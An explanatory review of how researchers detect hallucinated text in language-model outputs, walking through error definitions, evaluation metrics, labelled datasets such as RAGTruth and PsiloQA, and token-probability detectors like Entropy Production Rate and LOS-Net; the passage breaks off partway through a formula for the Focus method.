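# Detecting hallucinated text with uncertainty and input attribution, and whether a model can flag its own errors

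## What is a hallucination, and how is a detector of it tested?

In research on language models, a hallucination is generated text that is false or that the source supplied to the model does not support. Hallucinations usually read as fluently as the correct text around them, which makes them hard to detect by style, so researchers have looked for numerical signs. Uncertainty scores are calculated from the probabilities a model assigns to possible next words. Input attribution scores estimate how much each part of the input contributed to a given word of the output. Both kinds of score can come from the generator, which wrote the text, or from an observer, a different model that reads the text afterwards. It is not obvious in advance whether the generator's or the observer's scores are better at detecting hallucinations.

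### How a language model writes

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given a prompt, it computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A standard formula turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one. A selection rule then picks one token, sometimes the most probable one but often one drawn at random according to the probabilities. The model runs again on the prompt plus everything written so far, and repeats this until it produces a stop marker.

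Nothing in this loop checks the text against the world or against a document in the prompt. The probabilities describe which token is likely to come next, and a false continuation can be very likely. Hajji, Bouguerra and Arnez (2025), in *The Map of Misbelief*, note that each token becomes fixed context for all later tokens. An early error can therefore lead to others. If a biography opens with the wrong birth year, the ages further down will probably be wrong too.

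### Factuality errors and faithfulness errors

A factuality error is a statement that is false about the world. *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* (Boer, Brink and Ulmer, 2026) gives the example of an airline's chatbot that tells a traveller they have 90 days after a flight to claim a bereavement fare, when no such rule exists. The example is based on a real case in which a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada liable for its chatbot's misinformation.

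A faithfulness error is a departure from the source the model was given. *RAGTruth* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) includes an example where the source passage recommends having a 3D ultrasound between weeks 20 and 32 of pregnancy and adds that the best pictures come between weeks 24 and 30. The model's answer gave the recommended range, weeks 20 to 32, as the time for the best pictures.

An answer can be true but unfaithful to the text the model was given. Hajji and colleagues imagine a prompt stating that Google was founded in 2001 and a model that correctly answers 1998. They take this as an argument against dividing errors into factuality and faithfulness, but the division seems to describe the case well. Niu and colleagues faced the same question when they labelled data. If a model writes that a restaurant takes credit cards and the source doesn't mention it, they count a hallucination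 even if the claim is true, but they add a separate tag so that other researchers can decide differently.

*What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) finds no consensus on what the word "hallucination" means. Some authors count any fluent falsehood, while the strictest count only claims made with unwarranted certainty, which excludes hedged falsehoods. *HalluLens* (2025) excludes answers that have become wrong only because the world changed after training.

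Researchers use the words "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" in at least three ways. In the older usage, an intrinsic hallucination contradicts the source, and an extrinsic one adds something that the source can neither confirm nor refute. *FiRC-NLP at SemEval-2025 Task 3* (Tufa, Hassan and colleagues, 2025) follows this usage. *HalluLens* redefines "intrinsic" as any inconsistency with the input and "extrinsic" as inconsistency with the training data. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) uses "intrinsic" for text that is inconsistent with itself.

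The older and newer usages can classify the same data differently. Niu and colleagues found that baseless additions were clearly more common in their data than contradictions, so most of their hallucinations are extrinsic in the older usage. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) follows the newer usage and classes the same data as an intrinsic benchmark. A claim that a detector "works on extrinsic hallucinations" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which definition it uses, so "factuality" and "faithfulness" are safer terms.

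### What a detector has to work with

Detectors differ in how much access they have to the generator. A black-box detector has only the text of the answer and perhaps of further answers sampled from the same prompt. A grey-box detector also has the token probabilities. A white-box detector also has the generator's internals, including the activations (the numbers that pass between its layers) and the gradients, which measure how much an output would change if an input or internal value changed slightly. Many attribution methods need gradients and therefore white-box access.

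Companies that sell access to a closed model may return little more than the text. Niu and colleagues describe a common workaround for models such as GPT-4, which is to run the finished text through a fully open model and use that model's probabilities. The open model is then an observer, and the probabilities are its own, not the generator's.

Having a reference text to compare with also makes a large difference to a detector's performance. *SemEval-2025 Task 3* (Vázquez, Mickus and colleagues, 2025) reports on Mu-SHROOM, a competition in marking hallucinated passages. Slightly more than half of the submissions retrieved outside text to check the answers against. A randomly chosen submission with retrieval outscored a randomly chosen one without it about 70% of the time. When a detector with a reference beats one without, the reference may account for most of the difference.

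### Precision, recall and rare errors

A detector can judge a single token, a span of adjacent tokens, a named entity, a sentence or the whole answer. Judgments of small units are easy to combine into judgments of larger ones. For example, *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2026) gives each token a score between 0 and 1, flags every token above a threshold and joins neighbouring flagged tokens into spans. A verdict on a whole answer, however, does not locate the error. Researchers also score the same data at different levels. RAGTruth, the collection that Niu and colleagues built, has labels down to the word, but *Evidence-Aligned Entity Verification for Hallucination Detection in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) uses it to score whole answers.

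Precision is the share of flagged items that are hallucinated. Recall is the share of hallucinated items that the detector flags. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is high only when both are high.

Suppose a text has 10,000 tokens, of which 50 are hallucinated. A detector catches 40 of them and wrongly flags 400 others.

- Recall is 40/50, or 80%.
- Precision is 40/440, or about 9%.
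- F1 is about 16%.

Roughly ten of every eleven warnings are false, even though the detector flags only 4% of the 9,950 correct tokens and classifies 95.9% of all tokens correctly. Accuracy is not a useful measure here, because a detector that never flags anything scores 99.5%.

Precision and recall depend on the score threshold for flagging an item. Two summary measures cover every possible threshold instead. AUROC is the chance that the detector scores a random hallucinated item above a random correct one, with ties counting half. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect detector gets 1. PR-AUC is the area under the curve that plots precision against recall. It is usually estimated by average precision, which adds up the precision at each threshold, weighted by the increase in recall from the previous threshold. Random guessing gives a PR-AUC equal to the share of hallucinated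 items, which is 0.005 in the example.

If the detector above gives only two scores, flag and no flag, its AUROC is 0.88 and its average precision is 0.07. AUROC reflects how well it ranks hallucinated tokens above correct ones, while average precision reflects how reliable its warnings are here, where errors are rare. On a balanced test of 5,000 hallucinated and 5,000 correct tokens, with the same hit and false-alarm rates, AUROC stays at 0.88, but precision rises to 95% and average precision to 0.86. So a PR-AUC is hard to interpret without the share of hallucinated items, and a high AUROC alone doesn't guarantee usable warnings.

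Niu and colleagues prompted GPT-4-turbo to mark hallucinated spans in RAGTruth. It marked 60.9% of the hallucinated characters with a precision of 18.4%, for an F1 of 28.3%. The same method reached an F1 of 63.4% on the easier task of deciding whether an answer contained any hallucination.

Researchers also score detected spans by intersection over union (IoU), which divides the number of characters marked by both the detector and the labels by the number marked by either. Unlike F1 on whole answers, IoU penalises a detector that finds an error but marks too much or too little text. Researchers also use it to compare annotators with each other.

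### Three labelled test sets

RAGTruth, Mu-SHROOM and PsiloQA are three datasets that recur in this field, and they mark which parts of an answer are hallucinated. Rykov, Petrushina and colleagues (2025) built PsiloQA in *When Models Lie, We Learn*.

| | RAGTruth | Mu-SHROOM | PsiloQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled answers | 17,790 | about 2,400 | about 70,000 |
| Languages | English | 14 | 14 |
| Generators | 6 | 38 | 24 |
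| Did the generator have the reference text? | Yes | No | No |
| Who marked the errors | Two people per answer | At least three people per answer | GPT-4o |

The kind of error a collection contains depends on what the generator was given, which is shown in the fourth row of the table. RAGTruth tests faithfulness. In the other two collections, the generator had only a question and answered from memory, so the errors are factual ones, even though the annotators' rule was to mark whatever the Wikipedia reference did not support. A short question also limits what attribution can show, because it has few input tokens for an answer to depend on.

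Niu and colleagues gave six models the same 2,965 inputs. The tasks were to answer everyday questions from three retrieved passages, describe a restaurant or bar from structured data and customer reviews, and summarise news articles. The hallucinations arose naturally in the models' answers. Two annotators with relevant degrees marked each answer independently and sorted the errors into four types: evident or subtle conflict with the source, and evident or subtle baseless information. They agreed on 91.8% of answers and 78.8% of spans, and a third review followed where they differed considerably.

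Some of the labels depend on convention. When a field in the restaurant data was empty and the model treated it as a "no", the annotators counted this as a hallucination, and again tagged it so that anyone who disagrees can identify it. The error rate also varies by task and model. Hallucinations appear in 69% of the business descriptions and 29% of the answers to questions, and Mistral-7B produced almost five times as many faulty answers as GPT-4. A detector that scores whole answers could therefore beat chance on the pooled data just by recognising the task or the model. All six models date from 2023 or earlier, though *LUMINA* (2025) also uses a later extension with annotated answers from Llama-3-8B.

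For Mu-SHROOM, Vázquez and colleagues read Wikipedia pages and wrote one factual question about each. They generated several answers per question with open models, then kept one that was fluent and appeared to contain a hallucination or something else worth annotating. Because they selected answers this way, the dataset can't be used to estimate how often models hallucinate in ordinary use. Annotators highlighted the fewest characters they would have to change or delete to make the answer correct. Each character has a hard label, set by majority vote, and a soft label, which is the share of annotators who highlighted it. Besides IoU, the organisers measured how well a system's scores ranked the characters in the same order as the soft labels.

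On the test items, agreement between annotators ranged from an IoU of 0.49 in English to 0.87 in Italian. Part of this gap comes from group size, because some English answers had as many as 12 annotators, and a stray mark by one person lowers the overlap more in a larger group. Vázquez and colleagues checked this by drawing smaller groups of annotators, and found that group size did not explain the whole gap. People also disagreed about where a hallucination begins and ends. Detectors tended to score lower on the contested items, but the correlation was low to moderate (between 0.16 and 0.37 for IoU), so disputed boundaries account for only some of the detectors' failures.

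Mu-SHROOM also supplies logits, but only for the tokens the model wrote. Uncertainty scores based on a token's probability, or on how widely probability is spread across the candidates, require the logits of all the candidates. To compute these scores, a researcher has to run the generator again, which is possible because the models are open and the organisers released their scripts.

In PsiloQA, a model replaces the human annotators. GPT-4o read Wikipedia passages and wrote questions with reference answers. Then 24 models answered the questions without the passages, and GPT-4o marked the words in their answers that conflicted with the reference answer and the passage. Automatic filters removed refusals and badly formed questions. The labelling cost about $535. Rykov and colleagues estimate that labelling the question-answering part of RAGTruth, which is less than a tenth of the size, cost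 roughly $3,000.

To check the labels, three people marked 100 of the English test items. Their IoU with one another averaged 76.8%, and GPT-4o's IoU with their combined marks was 71.0%. The two figures are close, but the sample's margin of error is nearly ten points, and it covers only one of the fourteen languages. Rykov and colleagues warn that GPT-4o's proficiency varies between languages. Comparisons between detectors on PsiloQA also need some care, because the trained classifiers in their experiments read the Wikipedia passage along with the answer, while the uncertainty scores came from token-level signals and didn't check the answer against the passage.

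Researchers have since used models to label harder material. Min and colleagues had two OpenAI models, GPT-5 and o3, mark the errors in their mathematical test answers, and human raters gave the annotations 4.63 out of 5 for quality. Such labels are cheap and appear to be good, but a detector tested on them is penalised wherever it is right and the labelling model is wrong.

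## How do a token's logit, probability and entropy become a warning?

Anyone with access to a model's token probabilities can score an answer without generating more text. A detector gives each token a score, combines the token scores into one score for the answer, and flags the answer if that score passes a threshold. Detectors differ mainly in which information they keep, since each step discards some.

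### Logits and probabilities

Write $z_i$ for the logit of candidate token $i$ in a vocabulary of $V$ tokens. The softmax function converts logits to probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_{j=1}^{V} e^{z_j/T}}$$

The user chooses the temperature $T$. Lowering it concentrates the probability on the top candidate, and raising it spreads the probability more evenly. A very low temperature could therefore mislead a detector by making every answer look certain. Moslonka, Randrianarivo and colleagues (2025) note in *Learned Hallucination Detection in Black-Box LLMs using Token-level Entropy Production Rate* that OpenAI's interface and the open-source program vLLM typically avoid this problem by reporting probabilities at $T=1$, whatever temperature the user has set for sampling.

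Only the differences between logits matter in this formula. At $T=1$, logits of 2, 1 and 0 give probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and so do logits of 12, 11 and 10. A detector that uses the chosen token's raw logit would rate the second case as much more confident, while one that uses its probability would treat the two cases alike. The raw logit equals the logarithm of the token's probability plus $\ln\sum_j e^{z_j}$, which rises and falls with the overall level of the logits at that step. That level might help identify errors, or it might be noise.

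*Beyond Next Token Probabilities* (Bar-Shalom, Frasca et al., 2026) compares the mean logit and mean probability of an answer's tokens as signals of error in Llama-3-8B. When the model classified film reviews as positive or negative, the mean probability separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.73, against 0.59 for the mean logit. On HotpotQA, whose questions each require combining several facts, the mean logit did better, with 0.65 against 0.61. So a finding about one signal may not hold for the other.

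### Surprisal, entropy and margin

Surprisal depends only on the probability of the token that the model wrote, here $p_w$:

$$s = -\ln p_w$$

Token entropy takes in the whole distribution:

$$H = -\sum_{i=1}^{V} p_i \ln p_i$$

The margin is the difference in probability between the two most likely candidates, $p_{(1)} - p_{(2)}$. High surprisal, high entropy and a small margin count as signs of uncertainty.

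Suppose a model is writing the year a bridge opened, and each year is a single token. In one case, four years have probabilities of 0.42, 0.31, 0.17 and 0.10. In the other, the probabilities are 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01. The model writes the most probable year both times.

| | 0.42, 0.31, 0.17, 0.10 | 0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Surprisal | 0.87 | 0.03 |
| Entropy | 1.26 | 0.17 |
| Margin | 0.11 | 0.96 |

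The entropy of 1.26 is the sum of each probability times its surprisal: 0.42 × 0.87 + 0.31 × 1.17 + 0.17 × 1.77 + 0.10 × 2.30. It is close to the maximum for four candidates, which is ln 4, or 1.39. Some papers use base-2 logarithms, which give 1.82 bits for the same entropy, but the choice of base doesn't affect how a detector ranks tokens.

All three scores agree in this example, but they don't always. If the model instead samples the year that has probability 0.10, surprisal rises from 0.87 to 2.30. Entropy and margin stay the same, because neither depends on which token the model samples.

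Surprisal ignores how probability is spread among the other candidates. Bar-Shalom and colleagues give the example of a token with probability 0.5, where the remaining probability might all belong to one other candidate or be split among 50 with 0.01 each. Surprisal is 0.69 in both cases. Entropy rises from 0.69 in the first case to 2.65 in the second, making the second case more uncertain by entropy, but the margin also rises, from 0 to 0.49, making it less uncertain by that measure. Whether entropy or the margin is the better guide to errors probably depends on the kind of question. A model that confuses two particular dates would produce a small margin, while a model with no information about the date would produce high entropy.

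None of these scores distinguishes uncertainty about a fact from uncertainty about wording. If a model is equally likely to begin a sentence with "The bridge" or "It", its entropy is high at that point, even if it later assigns almost all the probability to the correct year. Moslonka and colleagues found such false alarms in their own detector, particularly at the start of answers.

### One score for a whole answer

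The most common way to combine token scores is to average them. Perplexity is the exponential of the mean surprisal over the $n$ tokens of an answer:

$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} s_t\right)$$

Because the exponential function always increases, perplexity ranks answers in the same order as mean surprisal and has the same AUROC. Averaging entropies instead of surprisals gives the length-normalised entropy.

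Averaging can hide a single bad token. The table below uses the surprisals from the example above, 0.87 for a doubtful token and 0.03 for a confident one.

| | 10 tokens, one doubtful | 50 tokens, one doubtful | 50 tokens, none doubtful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 1.14 | 2.36 | 1.52 |
| Mean | 0.114 | 0.047 | 0.030 |
| Perplexity | 1.12 | 1.05 | 1.03 |
| Maximum | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.03 |

The mean falls by more than half when the same doubtful year appears in a longer answer. A threshold of 0.1 would flag the short answer and pass the long one. The sum has the opposite fault, since a long answer with no doubtful tokens scores higher than a short answer with one.

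Taking the maximum avoids averaging out a bad token's score, but it gives long answers more chances to trigger a false alarm. If each correct token independently has a 1% chance of exceeding the threshold, a correct answer triggers an alarm about 10% of the time at 10 tokens, 39% at 50 and 63% at 100. The equivalent for probabilities is the minimum, because the token with the lowest probability has the highest surprisal.

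In the main comparison by Bar-Shalom and colleagues, the mean probability did better than the minimum for both models and all three datasets. With Llama-3-8B on the film reviews, for example, the mean had an AUROC of 0.73 and the minimum 0.57. A single improbable token is apparently harmless too often to be a good warning by itself. With raw logits, the minimum did better than the mean in two of the six cases, worse in three and the same in one. The maximum probability did worst, with AUROCs of 0.48 to 0.64, which makes sense because almost any answer contains at least one very predictable token.

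*HD-NDEs* (2025) gives averages a harder test. GPT-4o turned true statements into false ones by changing only a few words, such as saying that the earth doesn't orbit the sun. Six open models read both versions. Across four topics, mean probability had an AUROC between 0.49 and 0.61, and mean entropy between 0.45 and 0.56, so neither was much better than guessing. Dilution would produce this result because the two versions share most of their tokens, but it probably isn't the whole explanation when the sentences are so short. The models were also reading statements they had not written.

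### Four detectors that need only one answer

Four recent detectors try to get more out of these numbers without sampling further answers.

| | Entropy Production Rate | Calibrated Entropy Score | First-token confidence | LOS-Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilities used | Top 15 at each token | All, or the top 20 | Top 100 at one token | Top 1,000 at each token |
| Labelled answers | Only for the weighted version | Optional | None | Required |
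| Generators tested | 4 open models, 8B to 24B | 6 open models, 1B to 13B, and 4 from OpenAI | 3 open models, 7B to 8B | 3 open models, 7B to 8B |
| AUROC for wrong answers | 0.63 to 0.81 (weighted: 0.65 to 0.86) | 0.50 to 0.79 | 0.73 to 0.90 | 0.72 to 0.95 |

("8B" means eight billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. The LOS-Net range covers two of its three generators.)

The last row can't be used to rank the detectors, because each was tested with different questions, models and judges. For example, Moslonka and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.81 for mean entropy on TriviaQA, a collection of trivia questions. *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models* (Villani, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026) reported 0.62 to 0.77 for it on a dataset with the same name. Moslonka and colleagues sampled answers at a temperature of 1, while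 Villani and colleagues had their open models always choose the most probable token, and the models and prompts also differed. In all four papers the answers were mostly short, and the newest generator was GPT-4.1, from April 2025.

### Entropy Production Rate

The Entropy Production Rate is mean token entropy, adapted for closed models that return log-probabilities for only the most likely candidates at each step. Moslonka and colleagues put OpenAI's limit at 20. They calculate the entropy from the top $K$ candidates and ignore the rest, then average it over the answer:

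$$\mathrm{EPR} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_{t,k}\log_2 p_{t,k}$$

Here $p_{t,k}$ is the probability of the $k$-th most likely candidate at step $t$.

Calculating entropy from only the ten most likely candidates loses little. Moslonka and colleagues examined 180,000 tokens from Mistral-Small-3.1, a 24-billion-parameter model. At the median token, the candidates outside the top ten had a combined probability below 0.0001. Even if 40 further candidates shared that probability equally, they would add only about 0.001 to the entropy in natural logarithms. The loss could be larger at the most uncertain tokens, the ones that matter for a detector.

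This basic score needs no labels. A weighted version does, and it works as follows:

1. For each token, keep the 15 terms of the inner sum separate instead of adding them up.
2. For each of the 15 ranks, compute the average term over the answer and the largest term anywhere in it.
3. Fit a weight for each of these 30 numbers, plus a constant, by logistic regression on answers that a judge has marked correct or wrong.

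The averages measure overall uncertainty, and the maxima capture spikes that averaging would dilute. The judge was another language model, Gemma-3-12B, which agreed with human annotators on 95.7% of 1,333 answers.

On TriviaQA, the weights raised the AUROC from 0.75–0.81 to 0.82–0.86, an average gain of about 0.07. Moslonka and colleagues also applied the same weights to another question set, WebQuestions, without retraining. There the gain was only about 0.04, and the weighted score's AUROC was only 0.65–0.73. Some of what the regression learns therefore seems specific to the questions it was trained on.

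They also tried a task closer to faithfulness, writing 50 questions about one 81-page financial report and having the models answer with and without the relevant pages. The detector had to identify the answers written without those pages. The basic score had an AUROC of 0.73 to 0.91, and the weighted score 0.82 to 0.94. Entropy is evidently sensitive to a missing source, although this is easier to detect than an answer that misreads a source the model did have.

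Access to more candidates helps only up to a fairly small number. With Falcon-3-10B on TriviaQA, performance levelled off at about eight to ten candidates ($K$), well below the limit of 20.

### Calibrated Entropy Score

Villani and colleagues argue that a mean discards useful information about how the entropies in an answer are distributed. Their method begins with a calibration step. They collect answers from a model, have a judge pick out the correct ones, and pool the entropies of all the tokens in them. This gives a reference curve $F(x)$, the share of those tokens whose entropy is at most $x$. For a new answer, they compute the mean entropy $\bar{h}$ and the maximum entropy $h_{\max}$, look up both on the curve, and take the geometric mean:

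$$\mathrm{CES} = \sqrt{F(\bar{h}) \cdot F(h_{\max})}$$

If an answer's mean entropy is higher than the entropy of 80% of the reference tokens, and its maximum entropy is higher than that of 99% of them, the score is √(0.80 × 0.99), or about 0.89.

The score doubles as a statistical test. The null hypothesis is that the answer's entropies come from the same distribution as those of correct text, and a score above a chosen threshold rejects it. Villani and colleagues prove that both kinds of mistake become exponentially rarer as answers get longer. Their bound on the false-alarm rate is

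$$\exp\left(\frac{-2n(\mu-\mu_0)^2}{(\ln V)^2}\right)$$

where $\mu_0$ is the mean entropy of correct text and $\mu$ is the mean entropy that the threshold corresponds to. The proof assumes that the entropies of successive tokens are independent. That is roughly true for most answers in their data, though about 16% of the answers had a correlation above 0.3 in size between neighbouring tokens.

The guarantee is weak for answers of realistic length. With a vocabulary of 131,072 tokens, an answer of 50 tokens and a gap of 0.5 between $\mu$ and $\mu_0$, the upper bound on the false-alarm rate is 84%. Calculating entropy from only the top 20 candidates replaces $\ln V$ with $\ln 20$ and lowers the bound to about 6%. Real false-alarm rates may be far lower than either figure, but that doesn't follow from the theorem.

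Villani and colleagues tested the Calibrated Entropy Score on ten models and eight datasets, usually with 500 answers for each of the 80 combinations. It ranked first among seven single-pass scores in 43 of the 80 experiments, though by very little. Its median AUROC was 0.653, compared with 0.652 for both perplexity and mean entropy and 0.562 for the number of tokens in the answer. They used the same answers for calibration and testing, which would favour the score, if anything.

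Another oddity is that the perplexity and mean entropy baselines have identical AUROCs, to three decimal places, in all 80 experiments. Their formulas differ, so this is very unlikely to be a coincidence. It would happen if the code for perplexity took the exponential of the mean entropy instead of the mean surprisal. The results may therefore not test perplexity at all.

The claim that the distributions differ has better support than the detector built on it. Token entropies differed significantly between correct and hallucinated answers in 72 of the 80 experiments, but the differences were small. In the median experiment, the two cumulative curves were at most 10 percentage points apart. After Villani and colleagues subtracted each group's mean, the test found a difference in all 80 experiments, which they take as proof that the shape matters independently of the mean. But the subtraction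 could create such a difference by itself. If many tokens in both groups have an entropy near zero, subtracting a different mean from each group shifts those values by different amounts.

Labels were unnecessary, because pooling all the answers, right and wrong, gave the same median AUROC of 0.653. This isn't too surprising, because the reference curve only rescales the mean and the maximum and has a limited effect on how answers rank. Villani and colleagues also say that the rescaling makes one threshold usable across models and tasks. That would be a practical advantage over perplexity, but an AUROC calculated separately for each model and dataset doesn't test whether one threshold works across them.

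### First-token confidence

If someone asks who wrote *Hamlet*, the first word of a short answer largely settles whether the answer will be right. Gabriel and Wang, in *The First Token Knows*, build a detector on this idea. The model answers once, always choosing the most probable token. The detector skips spaces, punctuation and set phrases such as "Answer:" to find the first token with content. It then takes the top 100 probabilities at that position, rescales them to sum to one, and computes their entropy $H$. The confidence score is

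$$\varphi = 1 - \frac{H}{\ln 100}$$

The score is 1 when one candidate has all the probability and 0 when all 100 are equally likely. For the two years in the earlier example, the scores would be 0.73 and 0.96. The method needs no training, and because it doesn't average scores across the answer, the answer's length can't weaken the signal.

Gabriel and Wang tested three models on 1,000 questions each from TriviaQA and PopQA, whose questions cover people, places and works of varying fame. The first token's AUROC was 0.84 to 0.90 on PopQA and 0.73 to 0.79 on TriviaQA, with an overall mean of 0.820. They also sampled ten more answers to every question and measured how many agreed in meaning with the original, which gave a mean AUROC of 0.793. The first token was significantly better in three of the six combinations of model and dataset, and the other three showed no significant difference.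 Combining both signals raised the first token's AUROC by only 0.021 on average, so the first token already contained most of the useful information in the ten samples.

Gabriel and Wang did not compare the first-token method with perplexity or mean entropy, so their experiment doesn't show that the first token is better than an average over the whole answer. The method also requires an answer whose first word commits the model to a claim. A biography, for example, contains dozens of separate claims, and the first token bears on few of them.

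Access could also be an obstacle, because the method uses 100 probabilities and OpenAI's interface returned only 20, according to Moslonka and colleagues. Gabriel and Wang didn't test smaller numbers. A version with 20 might work about as well, since the top ten candidates usually hold nearly all the probability, but the remaining candidates are likely to matter most at the first token of an uncertain answer.

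### LOS-Net

The other three detectors use hand-designed formulas, even where a regression supplies the weights. Bar-Shalom and colleagues instead train a neural network, LOS-Net, to learn a pattern from the probabilities. It has about one million parameters, several thousand times fewer than the models it checks.

For each token in the answer, the network receives the 1,000 highest probabilities in descending order, the probability of the token that the model wrote, and that token's rank, meaning how many candidates were more probable. Sorting removes the candidates' identities, so the input shows, for example, that the second most probable token had a probability of 0.3, but not which token it was. The network is a transformer, the type that language models use, and it processes the whole sequence to output one score. Bar-Shalom and colleagues prove that it can approximate the mean, minimum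 and maximum scores as closely as desired, so in principle it can do at least as well as any of them.

It did better on all three datasets in the main comparison. The table shows AUROCs for two generators. "Best simple score" is the highest AUROC among the mean, minimum and maximum of logits and of probabilities.

| | Best simple score | Trained on written tokens only | LOS-Net |
|---|---|---|---|
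| Mistral-7B, HotpotQA | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| Mistral-7B, film reviews | 0.57 | 0.91 | 0.95 |
| Mistral-7B, film roles | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| Llama-3-8B, HotpotQA | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| Llama-3-8B, film reviews | 0.73 | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| Llama-3-8B, film roles | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.77 |

The middle column shows the better of two networks that received only the probability and rank of each written token. Adding the full distribution raised the AUROC by 0.02 to 0.06, so the large improvement on film reviews came mostly from training on labelled examples. Because a review is either positive or negative, a trained detector may learn when a particular model tends to misclassify reviews, which is a narrower skill than recognising hallucinations.

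The transfer results are consistent with that reading. When Bar-Shalom and colleagues applied a trained LOS-Net to a new dataset or generator without further training, it did not beat the simple probability scores. After brief further training on the new data, it beat them in 15 of 18 transfers to a new dataset and 15 of 18 to a new generator. A user would therefore need labelled answers from their own model and task.

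The network performs almost as well with only the ten highest probabilities as with all 1,000. With Mistral-7B on HotpotQA, its AUROC was 0.718 with the top ten and 0.729 with all 1,000. The top ten held 99.5% of the total probability on average.

### The cost beside sampling several answers

Methods that sample several answers must run the generator again for each one. An earlier version of *Learning on LLM Output Signatures for Gray-Box Behavior Analysis* (2025), by Bar-Shalom and colleagues, reports that Mistral-7B took an average of 1.93 seconds to write one answer on a server with eight graphics processors. At that speed, a method that needs five or ten answers would take roughly 10 to 19 seconds per question. LOS-Net takes about a hundred-thousandth of a second once the answer exists, after a training run that usually lasts less than an hour. Moslonka and colleagues report that their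 score takes about 80 microseconds, while SelfCheckGPT, which samples further answers and checks whether they are consistent with the original, takes at least 10 seconds.

The extra computation for sampling adds little accuracy on short factual answers. The unweighted Entropy Production Rate, which also needs no training, beat SelfCheckGPT with ten samples in six of eight comparisons on TriviaQA and WebQuestions. LOS-Net beat semantic entropy, which measures how far sampled answers differ in meaning, in all six combinations in the table above, though LOS-Net, unlike semantic entropy, learned from labelled examples. In the experiments of Villani and colleagues, a sampling method called embedding regression had a median AUROC of 0.665, only slightly above the Calibrated Entropy Score's 0.653.

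One advantage of sampling is that it can work without the generator's probabilities. SelfCheckGPT compares only texts, so it works with closed models that don't return probabilities. All four single-pass detectors need at least some of them.

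## Do uncertainty scores point to the hallucinated words?

If a detector flags a whole biography, the reader has to check every name and date in it, so marking the wrong words would be far more useful. Every token has an uncertainty score, so a detector could flag the highest-scoring tokens instead of averaging the scores. This is difficult because a model calculates each token's probability from everything before it, including any errors it has already made.

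### An invented name in three tokens

Suppose someone asks a model who designed a bridge. The model has no information about this and writes "Ellingsworth", an invented name that takes three tokens.

| | Ell | ings | worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.08 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| Surprisal | 2.53 | 0.11 | 0.02 |

The 0.90 is the probability that a name starting with "Ell" continues with "ings", not the probability that someone called Ellingsworth designed the bridge. Multiplying the three probabilities gives about 0.07 for the whole name, or a surprisal of 2.65, 95% of which comes from the first token.

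A detector that flags every token with a surprisal above 1 would mark only "Ell". This finds the error but covers just 3 of its 12 characters, for an IoU of 0.25. A threshold low enough to catch "worth" would also flag most of the correct text. Averaging surprisal over the name doesn't help either, because the mean of 0.88 is below the threshold. The detector could instead extend a flag from the first token to the end of the name, but this would be harder for an invented clause with no obvious end.

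### First tokens and later tokens

Snel and Oh (2025), in *First Hallucination Tokens Are Different from Conditional Ones*, measured this effect on RAGTruth. They took the answers of four open models, Mistral-7B and three sizes of Llama 2, and recovered the logits for each model's own answers. These answers contain nearly 6,900 hallucinated spans. The analysis went as follows:

1. Number the tokens in each hallucinated span by position, starting from the first.
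2. Group together all the tokens at the same position, so that the first tokens of all spans form one group, the second tokens another, and so on.
3. For each group, calculate how well a signal separates its tokens from the tokens that are not hallucinated.

The signals included entropy, perplexity, the probability of the written token and its raw logit. Snel and Oh also tried the mean and variance of all the logits at each step.

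Entropy and perplexity detected the first token of a hallucinated span with an AUROC close to 0.8 in all four models, but every signal was only slightly better than guessing on later tokens. The median span was six to eight tokens long, so even a perfect detector of first tokens would mark only about a seventh of a typical span. When Snel and Oh calculated the AUROC separately for each answer, the averages showed the same pattern, but the first-token AUROC varied heavily between answers.

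The 0.8 may also overstate how well entropy distinguishes errors from correct text. The correct tokens in the comparison include punctuation and word endings, which are easy to predict, whereas the first token of an error often begins a new name or phrase. Snel and Oh checked whether correct text shows a similar pattern, but they sorted its tokens by position in the answer, not by position in a name or phrase. A stricter test would compare the first token of a false name with the first token of a true one.

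### HalluEntity

Scoring whole names and phrases avoids part of the problem, because the detector no longer has to find every token. *Can Your Uncertainty Scores Detect Hallucinated Entity?* (Yeh, Kamachee and colleagues, 2025) introduces a dataset for this purpose called HalluEntity. It contains 157 biographies written by ChatGPT, divided into 18,785 "entities", of which 15% are hallucinated. An entity here can be a name, a date, a phrase such as "strategic thinking" or even a preposition.

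The labels come from an earlier dataset, FActScore, which splits each biography into short statements marked true or false. GPT-4o matched these statements to the words of the biography, and Yeh and colleagues checked and corrected the matches by hand. In "He was born on March 9, 1941, in Ramos Mejia", the date is right and the place is wrong, so only "Ramos Mejia" counts as hallucinated. Neutral words such as "he" and "on" count as correct.

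Yeh and colleagues tested five uncertainty scores, averaging each one over the tokens of an entity. Two were surprisal (which they call likelihood) and entropy. The other three adjust surprisal for context:

- **Claim-Conditioned Probability (CCP)** looks at the ten most likely candidates for a token and tries to ignore differences of wording. A second model judges which candidates agree with the written token and which contradict it, and the score depends on how the probability divides between them.
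- **Shifting Attention to Relevance (SAR)** multiplies a token's surprisal by how much the meaning of the sentence changes when that token is deleted.
- **Focus** scores only keywords, such as names and nouns, and gives every other token a score of zero. It also passes uncertainty from earlier tokens to later ones.

The last step of Focus is aimed directly at the "Ellingsworth" problem. For a keyword at position $i$, the score is

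$$y_i = h_i + 0.9\sum_{j<i} a_{ij}\,y_j$$

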